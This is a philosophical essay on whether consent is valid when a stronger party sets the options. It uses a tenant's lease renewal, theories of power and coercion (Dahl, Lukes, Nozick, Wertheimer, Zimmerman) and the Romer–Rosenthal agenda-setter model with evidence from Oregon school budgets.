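# Does consent count when the stronger party sets the options?

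## Consent, option sets and the ways of controlling them

Consent is agreement that changes what other people may do. People often give it by picking from a list that somebody else drew up. Suppose a tenant's lease is about to end, and her landlord offers her three new ones: twelve months at £1,250 a month, twenty-four months at £1,150, or a rolling monthly tenancy at £1,400. She prefers the two-year lease and signs it. The landlord has told no lies and made no threats, but he decided which options she had. She would rather have had another year at her present rent of £1,050, which he did not offer.

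Philosophers disagree about how much her signature settles. The question also arises outside housing, since employers, hospitals, shops and governments all write the terms they ask people to accept. Software now selects some of the options too. A social media feed ranks what its user will see, and an AI assistant may search a market and return a shortlist.

The tenant's *option set* is the alternatives she can actually choose between at that moment, with their drawbacks. It includes the three leases and moving out, which would mean a deposit, a van and perhaps a longer journey to work. The landlord is an *option-setter*, a party that decides, wholly or partly, what is in another person's option set or how it is presented. Other landlords and the city's planners are also option-setters, because they have helped determine the drawbacks of moving.

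### What consent does

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, borrows examples from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd in which consent separates a Sunday drive from a kidnapping, a football tackle from a battery, a gift from a theft and a dinner party from a trespass. The bodily movements in each pair may be much the same, but only the second wrongs someone. Philosophers call the ability to change what others may or must do in this way a normative power, and a person also uses one when she makes a promise. *Valid consent* is consent that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it.

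Enoch explains the power of consent by appealing to autonomy. If a woman's consent made no difference to who may touch her or use her belongings, she would not be the author of those parts of her life. He distinguishes two values within autonomy. Nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word. The tenant had the last word on which lease to sign but not on which leases were available, and Enoch notes that a person can also have or lack sovereignty over her available options. The reason for respecting her signature is therefore also a reason to ask who set her options.

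A simpler rationale for requiring consent is that it protects people, who are usually the best judges of their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* connects this rationale with John Stuart Mill. On this view, the tenant's choice is decent evidence that two years at £1,150 suits her better than one year at £1,250, but it is no evidence about the lease she never saw.

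Most of the work on when consent is valid comes from medical ethics. The usual conditions are competence, information and voluntariness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy qualifies each with "sufficiently", and much of the argument is about how much is sufficient. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a competent person under no pressure can still fail to give valid consent if she does not understand what she is authorising. The conditions also apply differently to consent and refusal. A patient who has misunderstood the facts cannot validly agree to an operation, but in present medical practice the surgeon must still respect her refusal.

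Of the conditions for valid consent, voluntariness is the hardest to meet when someone else sets the options. In Enoch's example, a man hands his wallet to an armed robber, even enthusiastically. He may be competent and fully informed about his two alternatives, but the robber still gains no right to the wallet.

### Permission and legitimacy

If the tenant's consent is valid, the landlord may charge her £1,150 in July. Whether he may continue to hold the power to decide, every two years, on what terms she keeps her home is a separate question about *legitimacy*, the moral standing of a party to hold and use a continuing power over others. Inferring that the power is legitimate from the permission to charge the rent requires an argument, but people easily make the inference without one ("she signed, so she has no complaint about the arrangement").

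Most of the theory of legitimacy is about states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes an authority that is merely effective, because people obey it, from one that has the right to rule. For John Locke, that right depends on consent, and nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it. On John Rawls's reading, Locke required consent both when a regime is founded and later from those who join it, who judge it by how it performs. But Locke did not think consent was enough, because a government that suspends the natural law is illegitimate whatever its subjects have agreed to.

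Thomas Hobbes was more permissive. He held that people who promise to obey a power that threatens them create a sovereign as legitimate as one they set up by covenant among themselves, provided it then protects them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the robber gains no right to the wallet.

John Simmons, who develops Locke's ideas, separates the moral justification of states in general from the legitimacy of any actual state. The same distinction applies to private power. A rental market may be a good thing, even for a particular tenant, but that doesn't give her landlord the moral right to change her terms as he likes. Max Weber used "legitimacy" to describe a fact about belief: a regime is legitimate if its people have faith in it. High rates of acceptance are evidence of legitimacy only in Weber's sense. Applying the moral sense to landlords or companies stretches a political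 idea, though this is more reasonable when their power lasts and leaving is hard.

### Seven ways to control an option set

An option-setter has more to work with than a pair of scissors. The landlord could do any of these:

- Remove an option: he stops offering one-year renewals at the old rent.
- Price it up: he still allows monthly tenancies, at £250 a month more than the two-year lease.
- Add one: he invites tenants to pay six months in advance, and those who decline begin to look unreliable.
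- Hide or misdescribe one: he does not mention that the law lets her stay on under the old terms while they negotiate.
- Arrange the choice: he prints the two-year lease first, with its box already ticked.
- Shape what the chooser wants: his newsletters tell tenants for years that responsible people sign long leases.
- Keep the power to change the options later: a clause lets him revise the terms at thirty days' notice.

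The third is the least obvious, because having more options looks like a gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a much more serious example from David Velleman. If patients may choose euthanasia, their families may pressure them to choose it, so removing the option can free patients from that pressure. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of how well off someone is. Only one of the landlord's seven moves has to reduce the number of options, and one increases it.

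*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) offers a precedent for this list, dividing manipulation into manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. Removing, pricing and adding belong under options, hiding under information, and shaping wants under psychology. Arranging the choice belongs partly under information and partly under psychology. The reserved power to change terms doesn't fit easily into any of the three, because it is a standing ability that the landlord may never use.

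### Three views of power

Do all of these count as exercises of power over the tenant? Political scientists debated a closely related question from the 1950s to the 1970s, and their answers differ in how many items on the list would count.

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from a simple intuition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would do so anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic left does. Dahl then gave the idea a measure. Let *w* be something A does and *x* a response by B. The amount of A's power is

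M = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*).

In his example, a student named Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. The formula doesn't require a threat, so it also applies to the landlord's omission. Someone would have to compare the chance that the tenant signs for two years when the letter leaves out the old rent with the chance when it includes it, and hardly anyone is able to do that. In his study of New Haven, Dahl looked instead at actual decisions and asked who initiated policies successfully, often over opposition, and who vetoed others' proposals, a method that identifies the winners of open conflicts.

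Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), that some of the most effective power never appears in a decision. People can also exercise power by working to sustain the values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up. Their best example comes from Dahl's material. Dahl concluded that a citizens' commission in New Haven was virtually powerless because it had neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the record was equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that the commission may have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called confining actual decisions to "safe" issues "nondecision-making". This is the closest match to the tenant's case, because she and the landlord never disagreed about renewal at £1,050 only because it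 was never up for discussion.

They still held that power requires a conflict of interests or values. If a sentry shouts "halt" and a trained soldier stops because he believes in obeying sentries, the sentry's rifle did not make him stop, and the sentry exercised no power. Steven Lukes criticized this condition in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). As quoted in the essay *Lukes on power*, he held that the "most effective and insidious use of power" prevents conflict from arising at all. The soldier agrees with the sentry because somebody trained him to. For Lukes, a conflict can be latent, a clash between the interests of the powerful and the *real* interests of people who may not be aware of having them.

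A serious objection to Lukes, and the main one, is that it is unclear who decides what a person's real interests are. If the tenant says she is content and a critic replies that she only thinks so, he may be replacing her preferences with his own, which is what he objects to when the powerful do it. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Dahl had already accepted part of Lukes's view. In a passage that *Two Faces of Power* quotes, he granted that an elite might bring about a "false consensus", but said that a researcher would still have to show this by examining concrete decisions.

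Lukes's answer seems right in principle, but many accusations of this kind fail to meet the standard it sets. Anyone who says that the newsletters manufactured the tenant's taste for long leases should offer a prediction, for instance that new tenants who never received the newsletters choose differently. Without such a prediction, we should accept the tenant's own account of what she wants.

### The difficulty for anyone who doubts consent

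Every option set has limits, and other people impose many of them. If that were enough to void consent, no one would ever have consented to anything. Robert Nozick makes this point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example about marriage. Twenty-six women and twenty-six men all want to marry, and everyone agrees on how to rank the members of the opposite sex, from A to Z and from A′ to Z′. A marries A′. B would have preferred A′ and B′ would have preferred A, but A and A′ are already married, so B and B′ marry each other. The same thing happens down the alphabet until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Each of them would have preferred any of the other twenty-five possible partners. Nozick says that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose as they did.

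He concludes more generally that limits set by nature never make a choice non-voluntary, and that limits set by other people do so only if those people had no right to act as they did. He accepts that a worker whose alternative to a job is starvation takes the job voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

Nozick's marriage example is convincing. His worker example is harder to accept, and much of the difference comes from how bad the worker's alternative is, which Nozick's test ignores. The test also settles a case only for someone who already knows who had a right to do what, and in disputes over wages or rents, people usually disagree about that.

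Serena Olsaretti proposes a rival test, which Colburn (2008) sets out and amends in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. A choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. Daisy lives in a desert city and stays only because the journey out would kill her. She stays non-voluntarily, even though no one put the desert there. Wendy's city has an impenetrable fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she likes the place and would stay anyway. Colburn adds that beliefs matter, so a bank manager who opens the safe at gunpoint acts non-voluntarily even if the gun, unknown to her, is empty. An option-setter can thus have the same effect as removing an alternative by letting someone believe it is gone. Colburn also counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it involves serious harm, and he judges each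 one on its own merits, so an option does not become unacceptable just because another is far better.

The two tests give different results for Daisy, and may well do so for the worker. Under both, a small or disappointing set of options does not void consent by itself. The tenant's lease is valid under Nozick's test unless somebody narrowed her options without the right to do so, and under Olsaretti's unless she signed because every alternative would have done her serious harm.

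Even if consent is defective, it does not follow that the transaction should be forbidden. If a bad option is the best a person has, taking it away without changing why it is her best adds "insult to injury", as Enoch puts it. Striking down the lease would not bring back the old rent, and it might only put the tenant on the street.

### The questions, in order

A sceptic therefore has to say which limits matter and why. It helps to ask first about the agreement itself, then about how the options and the wants behind the choice came about, and finally about what may happen to the options afterwards.

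1. What is the person agreeing to, a single act or a continuing power, and is she competent and informed enough to agree to it?
2. Who selected the options, and how much of the outcome did the selection decide?
3. Does the proposal leave her better or worse off than the *baseline*, the situation with which one compares it, and did the option-setter close off something better? Some philosophers hold that an offer can coerce in this way even while it improves her present position.
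4. If the option-setter did not narrow her options, does it still take unfair advantage of her weak position? That would be *exploitation*.
5. Where every option stays open, how far does the *choice architecture* (defaults, order, wording, effort) steer her?
6. Did she come to want this in response to what was available, so that her choice expresses an *adaptive preference*?
7. Can the option-setter change the options after she has agreed, and does she have any control over that power? If she has none, she is subject to what republican philosophers call *domination*, even if the option-setter never touches the terms. Her consent to today's lease may be perfectly valid and still do nothing to legitimise a power of that kind.

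## How far the choice of options can decide the outcome: a worked example

Nobody can say exactly how much of the tenant's new rent reflects her own preferences and how much reflects the landlord's selection of leases, but one can calculate the answer in a simple economic model. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, wanted to explain what American towns spend on schools and other services when an official, whom they call the agenda setter, writes the budget and residents can only vote yes or no. His power as an option-setter has one important limit, since the law decides what happens if his proposal fails.

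### The arithmetic

Suppose one person's vote decides a town's spending. She wants it as close to 50 as possible, so 40 and 60 are equally bad for her. The setter wants as much spending as possible, perhaps because he is a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the town's children need the money. He makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, E. If she votes no, spending falls back to a level r that both know in advance.

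She votes yes as long as E is no further from 50 than r is. When r is below 50 and E is above it, this means

E − 50 ≤ 50 − r, which is the same as E ≤ 2 × 50 − r.

The setter's best proposal is the largest E that passes, 100 − r.

| Fallback r | Setter's proposal | Distance of each from what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |

With a fallback of 0, the voter approves 100, twice the spending she wants. She knows all the figures, and nobody has lied to her, but her only choices are 100 and 0. She is indifferent between them, and the model assumes that she then votes yes. Without that assumption, the setter can propose 99, which she prefers to 0. Voting no would not get her 50, because nobody else can propose it.

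The setter gains more when the fallback is worse, because each unit cut from the fallback adds a unit to the budget the voter will approve. This one-for-one rate assumes she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If she minded overspending twice as much as underspending, a fallback of 0 would get the setter 75 instead of 100, but a lower fallback would still help him. He loses this advantage only when the fallback, r, is 50 or more, because she then rejects any increase. Similarly, the more a move would cost the tenant, the more rent she will pay to avoid it.

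In this model, a reform meant to protect the voter by requiring consent to more of the budget can leave the voter worse off. Suppose the law lets the setter spend 40 without asking and requires a vote only on anything above that. The fallback is then 40 and the town spends 60. If reformers require a vote on all spending, the fallback drops to 0 and the town spends 100. Romer and Rosenthal called this result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical", and warned that a plan then before Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero might strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain.

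### Amendments, rivals and hidden options

If residents can instead amend the proposal, somebody moves to replace 100 with 50, the voter agrees, and spending ends at 50 whether the fallback was 0 or 40. The setter can still choose not to call a vote, and he won't call one if spending already stands at 55 and he expects an amendment to 50. This is a nondecision of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described.

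The outcome depends heavily on who may amend. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature in which only the setter makes proposals, but she can make several in turn, each against whatever won the previous vote. The legislators foresee everything that will follow. On a single question, such as the size of a budget, she usually doesn't have complete control. When policy has three or more dimensions, she almost always gets her favourite outcome if there are enough rounds, whatever the original fallback was.

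Their example has four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z from best to worst. The fallback is z. Of three legislators, the first ranks the policies z, w, x, y, the second x, y, z, w, and the third y, z, w, x. Over three rounds the setter proposes y, then x, then w. The first and third legislators vote for each proposal because they can see that refusing y would eventually lead to x, and both prefer w to x. All three legislators prefer z to w, but they can't stay at z because a majority would always replace it with y in the last round. A majority can therefore consent at every step and still end up with a policy it likes less than the fallback, unlike the lone voter in the budget example, who never did worse than hers.

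Further rounds can also help the person who has to say yes. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) points out that she has a reason to turn down a tolerable offer in the hope of a better one if the proposer does not know exactly what she would accept. Laboratory committees are also less passive than the simple model's voter. When Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, gave one participant a monopoly over proposals, that person could bargain with the others but not impose a favourite outcome on them.

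Adding a second setter helps the voter only if the rivals gain from taking her vote away from each other. Suppose the fallback is 0 and two agencies each want their own proposal to win. If one proposes 100, the other can win with 90, the first can reply with 80, and so on until they reach 50. But if both want the town to spend as much as possible, neither has any reason to undercut, and both can propose 100. In a later experiment, reported in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) found that duplicating a bureau was not enough to make outcomes more efficient. The results depended on how many setters there were and how much they communicated with the committee.

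Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that rival proposers affect outcomes. Matsusaka's *Fiscal Effects of the Voter Initiative* found that state and local spending was about 4% lower in states where citizens could put their own measures on the ballot, though those states may also differ in other ways.

A longer list from the same setter is much less useful, as with the tenant whose landlord wrote all three of the leases she could choose from. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) predicts that a setter who is allowed to put two budgets to the vote at once should offer only one. In the example above, a second budget closer to 50 would only give the voter an option she likes better.

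So far the voter has known what she was voting on. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) drop that assumption in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. A proposer privately sees which policies are feasible and proposes one, and the responder often can't tell whether it is good for her. In their main example there are eight feasible policies and a one in four chance that she can evaluate his choice. He proposes something that benefits them both about 84% of the time, yet only 34% of his proposals pass, because she reasonably suspects that he chose the policy for his own benefit. Both would do better, on average, if he picked at random. Letting her choose from a menu can help them both if it is broad enough, but a narrow menu can make her even less likely to accept. A setter therefore gains less from controlling the options when people have reason to distrust him.

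### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the model because the amount its school districts could raise without a vote varied widely, and no superintendent in the 1970s could have influenced it. Districts needed voters' approval for anything more. The amount was roughly the district's 1916 tax base, increased by 6% for every year since. In many districts it was zero, or too low to keep the schools open. Some districts closed their schools for several months after voters rejected the budget, though this was rare.

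Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held votes on their 1971–72 budgets, allowing for differences in income, the local cost of school taxes and the number of students per household. They estimated that a district could not operate on a fallback below about $211 per student. Districts with fallbacks just below that threshold proposed budgets about 14.3% higher than districts with fallbacks just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the estimate is imprecise, but its direction matches the model's prediction.

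It is also far from the doubling in the worked example and follows a different pattern, with the advantage appearing as a jump at the point where the schools would close. Above that point, districts with higher fallbacks proposed somewhat larger budgets, the opposite of what the simple arithmetic predicts. A version of the model in which the setter is unsure who will vote allows either direction. The Oregon figures are therefore good evidence that the threat of closure raised budgets, but poor evidence for the formula 100 − r.

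The voters were also not fully informed. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and people voted almost exactly as if this money did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimated that the aid raised proposed budgets by about 30%, with no reduction in local taxes. The aid also counted towards the fallback, and if voters had known about it, nearly all the districts would have been above the closure threshold. Part of the setters' power in Oregon came from voters believing that their alternative was worse than it was. Their consent rested on faulty information, unlike the consent in the worked example.

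The setters made mistakes as well. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first vote. Of the 42 that failed, 16 resubmitted the same budget and three proposed a slightly larger one. All of them had passed a budget by the fourth vote.

A later change in the law tested the fallback's effect more directly. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let Oregon districts whose budgets failed spend at least as much as the year before, in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared the two regimes in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for large budgets. This is the strongest evidence for the model's main lesson, because the fallback changed while the setters kept their monopoly over proposals.

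A better fallback does not undo what the setter has already won. If a town spent 100 last year and the law makes that amount the new fallback, a voter who wants 50 can block any increase but can't lower spending unless the setter proposes a cut. Something similar happens with lasting goods such as buildings, where this year's fallback depends on what past votes have paid for. *Bureaucrats, voters, and public investment* (Barseghyan and Coate, 2014) shows that in the long run the voter ends up with more of these goods than she wants, and that even the fallback can be above her preferred level.

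Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found that among 544 New York districts, the large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while the small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found that Oregon's large districts used low fallbacks, and the implied threat of closure, to get more than voters wanted between 1981 and 1986. But Holcombe (1975), in *A public choice analysis of millage issue elections for financing public schools*, did not find spending above the median voter's preferred level in either of two tests. A monopoly over proposals doesn't always produce a large effect, perhaps because officials in a small district want much the same thing as their neighbours.

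### Influence and wrongdoing

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Even if it predicted every budget perfectly, it would not show whether the setter had acted wrongly, because it measures how much the setter influences the outcome, and influencing people is often legitimate.

Imagine two towns that each have a fallback budget of 0 and approve a budget of 100. In the first, the fallback comes from an old law that nobody now in office had anything to do with. In the second, the superintendent spent years lobbying to abolish a guaranteed budget of 40 so that voters would have to accept his proposals. The arithmetic is the same, but voters in the second town have a complaint against their superintendent that voters in the first don't. Romer and Rosenthal describe the setter as making a "threat" in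 either case. Whether it is a threat in the moral sense depends on a moral baseline, which the model doesn't include.

It also doesn't show that 50 was the right amount to spend, since a setter who gets more than the voters wanted may still benefit their children. In 2000, California lowered the majority needed to approve school building bonds from two-thirds to 55%, which gave districts more freedom to propose what they wanted. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, estimated the effect of this change using 7,511 bond elections in eight states. They found that voters tended to prefer more classroom space, while districts preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. Even so, they estimated that without the change, investment would have been substantially lower and student achievement would have grown 19% less.

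Finally, unlike a contract, a referendum binds the people who voted no. The Oregon results concern what majorities approved, and a resident who opposed the budget did not consent to it just because her neighbours did. The worked example avoids this problem by having only one voter, who agrees to spend 100 and has good reason to.

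## Testing the proposal: threats, offers and who closed off the alternatives

The imaginary superintendent who lobbied to abolish his town's guaranteed budget of 40 can now ask the voters to approve 100. His proposal does them no harm compared with the 0 they would get by refusing, but it is much worse than the 40 they used to have. Whether he is making a threat or an offer depends on which of these is the baseline. The distinction matters because a threat usually invalidates consent, while accepting an offer ordinarily counts as consent.

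### Nozick's conditions

Five years before *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick published an essay called *Coercion* (1969), which most later work on the subject uses as its starting point. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, a robber coerces a woman into handing over her purse if six things are true:

- He wants to stop her from keeping it.
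- He communicates something to her.
- His message is that if she keeps the purse, he will do something that makes keeping it worse for her than giving it up.
- She finds this credible.
- She gives him the purse.
- Part of her reason is to make it less likely that he will do what he said.

On Nozick's analysis, coercion has to succeed, so if the person threatened refuses, the threatener has only attempted it. A thief who snatches a purse without a word doesn't coerce its owner either, because Nozick was interested in pressure that works through the victim's own decision. An older tradition also counted direct force as coercion and took imprisonment as a central case. Nozick's narrower idea suits questions about consent, since someone whose purse is snatched hasn't agreed to anything.

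The third condition causes difficulty because ordinary sellers also make refusal unattractive. A travel agent will provide a holiday only if the customer pays, and a drug company with the only cure for a fatal disease could truthfully say "your money or your life". To separate these cases from robbery, one can compare the outcomes of accepting and refusing, and check whether the one the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. The robber's victim would rather lose her purse than be hurt, and being hurt is worse than walking home unharmed, so she has received a threat. The customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, which leaves her where she started, so she has received an offer.

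### Predicted and moral baselines

Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean either predicted or required. A teacher may expect a pupil to be late, in the first sense, and still expect him to be on time, in the second. What is predicted and what is required usually coincide. For example, pedestrians don't predict that they will be robbed, and nobody ought to rob them. Nozick gave two examples in which the two differ.

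In one case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says that he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what the slave expected, which was a beating, but a threat when compared with how the owner ought to treat him, which is not to beat him at all.

In the other case, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also do something disagreeable. Compared with what the addict expected, this is a threat. But if morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs, the comparison is with getting nothing, and the new terms are an offer.

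Nozick thought both the owner and the dealer were making threats. His rule was that when the predicted and morally required courses of events differ, the baseline is whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course, and the addict prefers the predicted one. In effect, a proposal then counts as an offer only if refusing it would leave the recipient no worse off than either course would.

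The rule gives plausible answers in both cases, but it is hard to see why preference should have this role. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should also matter when the baselines coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is hard to go that far because most workers would like to draw a salary for doing nothing, so a manager who says he will fire people for shirking would count as coercing them.

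Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the predicted baseline also gives odd results for prices, an objection repeated in Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). If a butcher has always charged £10 for a steak and now asks £12, his customer is worse off than she predicted, yet he hasn't threatened her. Frankfurt argued that a price rise is a threat only if the butcher takes improper advantage of having the customer in his power. Zimmerman instead asked what the customer could do for herself if the butcher had made no proposal. If she can buy a steak elsewhere for £10, the new price is merely unattractive. He also doubted that a threat has to be improper. In an example he takes from Daniel Lyons, a donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give and his demand may be just, but he is still making a coercive threat.

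The tenant is in much the same position as the butcher's customer. Her rent is going up from £1,050 to £1,150, and last year's rent is a natural baseline. But the landlord has little power over her if similar flats are available nearby at £1,050 and moving is cheap. The same increase puts her under serious pressure if moving would ruin her.

### What the recipient is entitled to

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the best-known defence of a moral baseline. In his test for coercion, the proposer must indicate that if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. She must also have no reasonable choice except to give in.

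*Coercion* (Garnett, 2018) adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer that show why the first part of the proposal is attractive. Two men in different towns urgently need the same medicine. One buys it from a private pharmacist for $50, a fair price that he can easily afford. The other goes to a public pharmacist whose job is to dispense it free, but she demands a $50 kickback before she will hand it over. Both men face the same immediate choice, and both pay because they need the medicine. But only the second can reasonably ask for his money back, because he already had a right to the medicine.

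The second part of the test excludes trivial threats. Whether a threat meets it also depends on what the proposer demands. The threat of a beating may make signing a contract someone's only reasonable choice, but it would not make committing murder his only reasonable choice.

Wertheimer developed his test from American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and medical consent, and it works well for deciding whether an agreement binds. It works less well for coercion that nobody thinks is wrong. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Most people would say that she coerces the gunman and is right to do so. Like Nozick's test of voluntariness, Wertheimer's test is also little help when people disagree about their rights.

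Zimmerman made a version of this complaint against Nozick's later view of wages. Socialists and defenders of the free market both assumed that coercive wage bargains would count against capitalism. If we have to decide whether capitalism is just before we can call a wage bargain coercive, Zimmerman asked, "at that point who would care?" The finding would add nothing to the argument over capitalism.

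Zimmerman also thought that a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. A woman being robbed does what she most wants to do in the circumstances when she hands over her purse. But she wants not to face the choice at all, and the robber takes away her freedom by frustrating that desire. On the moral account, the slave owner goes wrong by attaching a condition to something he owes unconditionally. This is true, but in Zimmerman's view it leaves out what the owner does to the slave's freedom.

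### Zimmerman's coercive offers

Zimmerman accepted that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, one that the slave is glad to receive. He then tried to show that an offer can be welcome and still coerce. His account, without its moral alternatives, runs as follows:

1. Start from what the recipient could predict without the proposal. If he would rather have the proposal than not, it is an offer.
2. Look for a different starting point that he would strongly prefer. The slave would much rather not be a slave than choose between a beating and a chore.
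3. Discard any starting point that is not feasible at the time, given the state of history, technology and the economy.
4. Ask whether the proposer actively prevents him from being at one of the remaining starting points. If so, the offer is coercive.

Without the third and fourth steps, every offer would be coercive, since everyone can imagine a better bargaining position. The fourth step also determines how to treat the burden on the proposer. The owner would lose a great deal by freeing the slave, but this doesn't make freedom unfeasible, because the owner is preventing it. If others had enslaved the person and he had merely failed to help, the burden of helping would count.

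Zimmerman added that coercion requires a large enough difference between giving in and refusing. Where *u* stands for how good an outcome is for the recipient and *n* is a threshold, the condition is

*u*(comply and avoid the consequence) − *u*(refuse and suffer it) ≥ *n*.

The difference is enormous for someone facing a gun. It is presumably negative for someone told "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together", since she would rather retie her shoes than pay. Zimmerman's hard case is "your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer". Going by the prices, the victim is only a dollar better off paying than refusing, so the proposal coerces her only if *n* is very low. Zimmerman left the threshold vague, which is probably unavoidable.

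### Kidnappers, monopolists and prosecutors

Zimmerman tested his account on several pairs of cases. The most useful pair is set on an island with two factories, where all the jobs are much worse than those on the mainland. One factory owner kidnaps a man and abandons him on the island's beach, planning to return the next day and offer him a job that will keep him from starving. The rival owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job.

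Either job is better than starving, so both proposals are offers, and both owners exploit the man's misfortune. But Zimmerman says that only the kidnapper coerces him. The rival wrongs the man only if the wage is unfairly low, whereas the kidnapper wrongs him first by making him vulnerable and again by taking advantage of it. The man's options on the beach are equally bad whoever reaches him first, so the difference between the two proposals depends on how his options became so limited.

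The penicillin cases involve a market without a kidnapping. In the first, a dealer quietly buys up all the penicillin and then offers some to an infected patient at an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the dealer coerces the patient. In the second, an accident destroys all the penicillin except the dealer's, and he asks the same price. Zimmerman thinks that this dealer exploits the patient but does not coerce him, although the price, the illness and the lack of alternatives are again identical.

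An offer can be coercive even if the proposer didn't cause the emergency, provided he took away the other person's means of escaping it. Suppose a man knows that his acquaintance can't swim and is about to go boating, so he removes the life jacket from the boat. The boat capsizes through no act of his, and he offers an easy rescue in exchange for the acquaintance's life savings. His offer is coercive because the acquaintance would have been floating safely without his interference. The proposer doesn't have to have created the original disadvantage either. A slave owner who bought a slave from someone else still coerces the slave as long as he prevents the slave from becoming free.

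To test whether a proposer's intentions matter, Zimmerman compared two prosecutors. The first believes he has a very strong case and charges a man with trafficking in heroin. He only later thinks of offering a plea to the lesser charge of possession in return for evidence against the man's accomplices. The second believes his case is weak on both charges, but knows the defendant doesn't realise how weak. He brings the trafficking charge to scare the defendant into pleading guilty to something less. In both cases the prosecutor has made the defendant face the greater charge, and the defendant would rather face the lesser one. Zimmerman thought that only the second prosecutor makes a coercive offer, and concluded that intention matters in at least some cases. He admitted that he didn't know why it should matter in some and not others.

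A simpler explanation does not depend on intention. According to *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), a prosecutor may normally induce a guilty plea by threatening to charge a defendant with other crimes that she has good reason to believe the defendant committed. The threat is permissible because carrying it out would be permissible. Only the prosecutor with the strong case has such reason. The other prosecutor also exploits the defendant's ignorance of the evidence, which would be a reason to doubt the plea even if he had brought the charge in good faith. The example of the two prosecutors therefore supports a purely non-moral account less than the example of the factory owners does.

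### Prevention and the right to prevent

According to Nozick, a worker who takes a bad job to avoid starving does so voluntarily as long as everyone else acted within their rights. Zimmerman asks instead whether employers prevent workers from having a feasible alternative that they would strongly prefer. In the eighteenth century, some factory workers had been better off in the countryside before landowners enclosed the common land. As long as a return to village life was still viable and capitalists prevented it, the wages they offered were coercive. Wages were no longer coercive once industry had made some workers richer than village life could, but before any workable socialism was possible. Of modern wages, Zimmerman says only that even fairly good ones may be coercive if a humane socialism is feasible and capitalists are preventing it.

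A single employer usually closes off few of a worker's alternatives. In a perfectly competitive market, if one employer withdrew his offer, the worker could get the same wage from another. Zimmerman's argument works only if we imagine removing the whole practice of offering such wages, which shifts attention from the individual employer to what employers do together, such as breaking unions or lobbying against them. Similarly, the tenant's landlord, if he is one of hundreds, has closed off little by withdrawing a lease at £1,050, but landlords who jointly block the building of new flats close off far more.

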